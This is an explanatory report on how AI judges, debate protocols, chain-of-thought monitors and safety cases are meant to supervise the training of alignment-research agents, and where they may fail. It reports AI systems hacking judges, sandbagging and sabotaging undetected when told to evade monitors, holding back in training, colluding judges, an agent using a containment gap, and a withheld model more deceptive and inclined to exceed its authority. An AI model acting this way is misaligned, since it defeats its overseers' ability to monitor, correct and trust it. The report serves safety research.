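Defenders of these plans can point to fuzzy tasks that models already do well, such as writing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others have suggested that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing quite reliably, so models may have learned it directly from human feedback. They suggest training on a checkable substitute, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that this makes the model better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will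 learn to predict their flawed results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They also say that, in practice, some failures may appear only over days of agent work, so observing them would take long and expensive runs. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Researchers could use existing models for a first test of whether scored success predicts unscored success. They would rank several models by their scores on automated research benchmarks, then have each work on the same unpublished questions and see whether the ranking holds. Each attempt would cost up to a few thousand dollars in model calls, plus computing, and would take days of an expert's time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's newer models Opus 5 and Fable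 5, which would supply part of the data. Finding out whether training causes the improvement would require testing one model before and after it trains on scored research tasks.

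## Assumptions in plans to supervise training with AI judges and monitors

Companies want to use AI agents for alignment research, and those agents have to be trained. Training them requires rewarding good work and noticing bad behaviour, and people can't do either quickly enough on long tasks. Developers therefore plan to use AI systems for both, and some also plan to write a formal argument that the trained system is safe.

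### Today's models as judges of the next generation

In their post about the August 2026 debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training their successors, because many tasks have no other practical source of reward. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it can't check whether another programmer could maintain the code, and it can't score open-ended research. People can judge these things, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments). One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, and a training run needs a reward for tens of thousands of attempts. Instead of scoring each attempt, people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

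The plan needs the judge to stay reliable as the trained model becomes stronger than the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't expect a judge to manage this alone. In every setup they tried, a model trained without an opponent learned to hack the judge. They suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training prevents it. Debate prevented the hacking in their experiment, but only when the critic had a word limit. The plan therefore depends on the debate's rules as much as on the judge. If each generation of models judges the next, those rules must also work for pairs of models they haven't been tested on.

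Whether human audits would catch a trick depends on how often it appears and whether the auditors can recognise it. Suppose a trick appears in one output in 1,000. An auditor who reads 500 outputs has a 39% chance of seeing it. If training rewards the trick until it appears in one output in ten, a sample of 500 will contain about 50 examples. Auditors would easily notice 50 notes forged in the judge's name. But if the trick is a subtly wrong conclusion that they can't recognise, they could approve all 50. Audits therefore protect best against the crude hacking that the debate experiments have mostly produced.

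Kenton and colleagues suggest a way to test debate on tasks without an answer key. Researchers would train a small model with a small judge, then estimate the quality of its answers with a more powerful model not used in training. This assumes that the powerful model isn't fooled by the same tricks as the small judge, although models tend to share mistakes. The test also can't be run on the most capable model, because there is no stronger model to check it.

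Researchers could avoid both problems by training a current model on questions with hidden answers, using judges that are one, two and three generations older, and measuring how quickly each judge's verdicts diverge from those answers. This would show how large a gap between model and judge the rules can tolerate, although only for tasks with known answers.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

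A judge scores a model's finished work, while a monitor looks for bad intent behind it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a second model can read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it says so in its reasoning.

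The plan assumes that the model's written reasoning contains the information that would reveal bad behaviour, and that training doesn't remove it. There is a good argument for the first assumption. A model can do only so much work internally before it produces the next word, so on hard problems it has to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division. It writes these for its own use, whereas the human simulator writes its answers for a supervisor and reports what the supervisor would believe.

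This difference can disappear in training. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives higher rewards when it sounds harmless, the model learns to write reasoning that the grader will reward, and its reasoning becomes a kind of human simulator. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answers, so rewarding polished answers could change how the model writes everywhere.

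Researchers stated this assumption early. In mid-2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a paper that called written reasoning valuable but "fragile" for monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations. According to a summary by the marketing agency Winsome Marketing, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. By April 2026 OpenAI had also found that reasoning models struggle to control what their chains of thought contain, which was reassuring because it makes it harder for them to hide anything there.

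OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, undercut this reassurance. It reported that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to the trade site Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

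OpenAI gave several reasons not to overinterpret this. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument about long division, because a model has less need to write down its work on an easy task. But Astra's monitorability also declined in standard tests. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's at most output lengths.

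A decline in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. Suppose each model misbehaves in 100 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's. Astra would get half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. The flag count alone therefore can't show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed more. Flags based on actions, such as deleting files, wouldn't have this problem, and OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved.

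A model's architecture, as well as its training, can threaten written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers of a network repeatedly, letting them do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

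OpenAI has also added monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's words. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors. It depends on a similar assumption, that a classifier will recognise kinds of bad intent its developers haven't seen.

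The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this monitoring very probably won't be able to do its current job. Tests can track the decline only for misbehaviour that the testers can recognise, usually because they set it up. The baseline strategy for eliciting latent knowledge had the same limitation. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed monitorability as the first safety check that AI companies would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify when a model would need the check or what evidence would pass it.

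### A safety case for debate, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued that AI developers and regulators could use them too. In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving applied the method to debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

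The example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and replaces one to two weeks of human work. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the data centre is reset. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. Its developers have trained it with prover-estimator debate or a similar protocol, and they keep training it while it works.

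The argument has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, the agent's error rate stays low in use, and a low error rate is enough to prevent disaster. Each rests on smaller claims, and the table lists the support a developer could offer for the most important ones.

| Main claim | Smaller claim | Support | Kind of support |
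|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plays well | Models with realistic computing power can play well | A theorem about the protocol | Proof |
| The agent plays well | Training has settled | Rewards level off and outputs look reasonable | Evidence |
| The agent plays well | It has settled on the best play | Results for much simpler games | Weak argument |
| The agent plays well | The agent didn't hold back in training | Early ideas only | No reliable test |
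| Good play means correct answers | Debate matches a judgement of every branch | A theorem about the protocol | Proof |
| Good play means correct answers | Judging every branch would find the truth | Theory and trial debates | Argument, some evidence |
| Good play means correct answers | Small errors don't change the verdict | None | No known test |
| Errors stay rare | Continued training corrects any drift | Checks that the training works as designed | Argument, some evidence |
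| Rare errors can't cause disaster | Sabotage needs many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks | Argument |

Holding back in training, known as exploration hacking, is a problem because training can reinforce only what a model tries. A debater that never uses a certain strong counterargument will never learn to use it, however much reward it would earn. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues want evidence that the agent hasn't passed up large rewards in this way, and they call the lack of a robust method for getting that evidence a major gap. One of their ideas is to take many samples from a trusted model and compare the rewards of the best ones with what the agent earns. If the agent earns much less, it may be holding back. But the trusted model is probably weaker than the agent, so matching its best samples wouldn't show that the agent is doing all it can. They called their claim that exploration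 hacking is the most likely obstacle at this stage "mostly a hunch" and left its evidence box empty.

The claims about correct answers refer to a larger process, in which people would judge every possible line of argument. Debate is a shortcut for this process. With ten possible replies at each of six turns, there would be a million lines, and a debate follows one. The larger process could go wrong even if people's judgement were unbiased. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument behind them, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to run. A debater might also use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. Cross-examination was the 2019 remedy for this. Prover-estimator debate, which deals with obfuscated arguments, doesn't include cross-examination, so it reopens a problem that an older protocol had addressed. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues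 hope that a future protocol will combine the two.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of their safety case to secure. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, so the concern is systematic ones, such as those made when a claim appeals to people's biases or emotions. Researchers can compare judges with the correct answers in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do badly on questions without answers, and nobody knows what level of error is low enough. The case also relies on an AI judge, because a model simulates the human one during training. That model might deliberately misrepresent people's judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues propose tests to show that it isn't capable of such deception, but they doubt that this will work for a sufficiently capable judge.

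The last claim depends on a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one session and 1% of them are bad, spread at random. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions, the chance that the agent takes at least that many is less than one in a million. If it requires only eight, the chance is about 78%. People estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires by thinking through possible attacks, so the most precise part of the case rests on one of the least certain numbers. An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread. Over 100 sessions, a 1% rate could mean ten bad actions in each, or one session in which every action is bad.

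Developers would also put each finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. This gives little protection against a paper that exploits a weakness the judge always has, and a panel of AI reviewers that all make the same mistakes has the same problem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concluded that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument also doesn't cover settings where a single action could be catastrophic, because continued training would correct the agent too late.

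### A safety case for a training run

*An alignment safety case sketch* concerns a system that has finished its main training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for focusing on justifying a finished system, since established safety engineering uses a case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation.

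The guidelines cover alignment training, containment, monitoring, operations and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external use of the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought they would put the industry far ahead of its current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

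Containment is the easiest part to support with evidence. OpenAI recommends using versions of the model saved during training to attack the isolated environment that is supposed to contain it, then closing the gaps they find. A later, more capable version may still find a gap that an earlier one missed, so the tests have to be repeated as training continues. About a week before the guidelines appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had used such a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

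The guidelines on alignment training rest more on argument. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, review the training data and adjust graders to penalise such exploits. This assumes they notice the exploits. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and stop at set thresholds. If they track this by reading the model's reasoning, the check becomes less reliable as that reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

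Monitoring needs high recall, meaning the monitor catches a large share of all misaligned actions. In October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 such incidents has 95% recall on them, but its recall in real training is unknown because nobody can count the incidents that it and everyone else missed. There is no obvious direct test for this, so researchers can only plant incidents as unlike the recorded ones as possible.

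By November OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence that there were none if subversive reasoning can't be detected.

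Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from the reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

### Whether writing assumptions down brings discovery forward

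Monitorability is the best example of a condition that researchers identified in advance. They called written reasoning fragile in mid-2025, OpenAI had a way to measure its monitorability by December, and the company reported a decline when it released Astra nine months later. Barnes and Christiano, by contrast, discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments after the fact. The sketch of a safety case for debate likewise identified stability as an unsupported condition in May 2025, a month before the protocol that needs it was published. The sketch also warned of claims that play on judges' emotions. In the MATS team's run on competition mathematics, published in July 2026, the critic learned to win with harsh, emotional attacks.

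That last case also shows that a warning isn't enough, since the run's critic went wrong in much the way the sketch had described. *AI safety via debate* had already listed biased judges among its worries in 2018, but listing a worry doesn't make anyone test for it. A safety case could do so if a decision depended on it, because missing evidence would then delay a training run and cost the company money. Pre-release tests have had this effect. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after they showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority.

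The same pressure gives a company a reason to fill the box with weak evidence, especially if it writes and approves its own case. Evidence that looks strong can also be wrong. The sketch's central step called for a proof that the protocol works, and the proof published the next month contained an error that took about a year to correct.

A more basic objection is that a list contains only what its authors thought of. For example, a forum commenter pointed out, after the protocol appeared, that the two debaters must have similar abilities. The sketch may meet this condition, because a single system plays both debaters during training, but it doesn't list it. A developer who used a smaller model as the critic to save money would find no warning there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a long-running model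 that none of the company's existing pre-release tests had captured. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. That is a sensible way to lengthen a list, but each new entry comes after a failure.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues tried to answer the objection within the safety case by adding a claim that there are no further important problems. The evidence would be that enough people have tried to find some. They didn't say how much searching is enough, but a method biologists use to count animals they can't see can give a rough estimate of how many problems remain. Suppose two teams search the same safety case separately. One finds ten problems, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, and the total is around 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving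 about six.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both have read the same papers and worry about the same failures, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If the lists had seven problems in common instead of four, we would conclude that hardly any remained to be found. The second team should therefore include people who don't work on debate and people who aren't paid by the company that needs the case approved.
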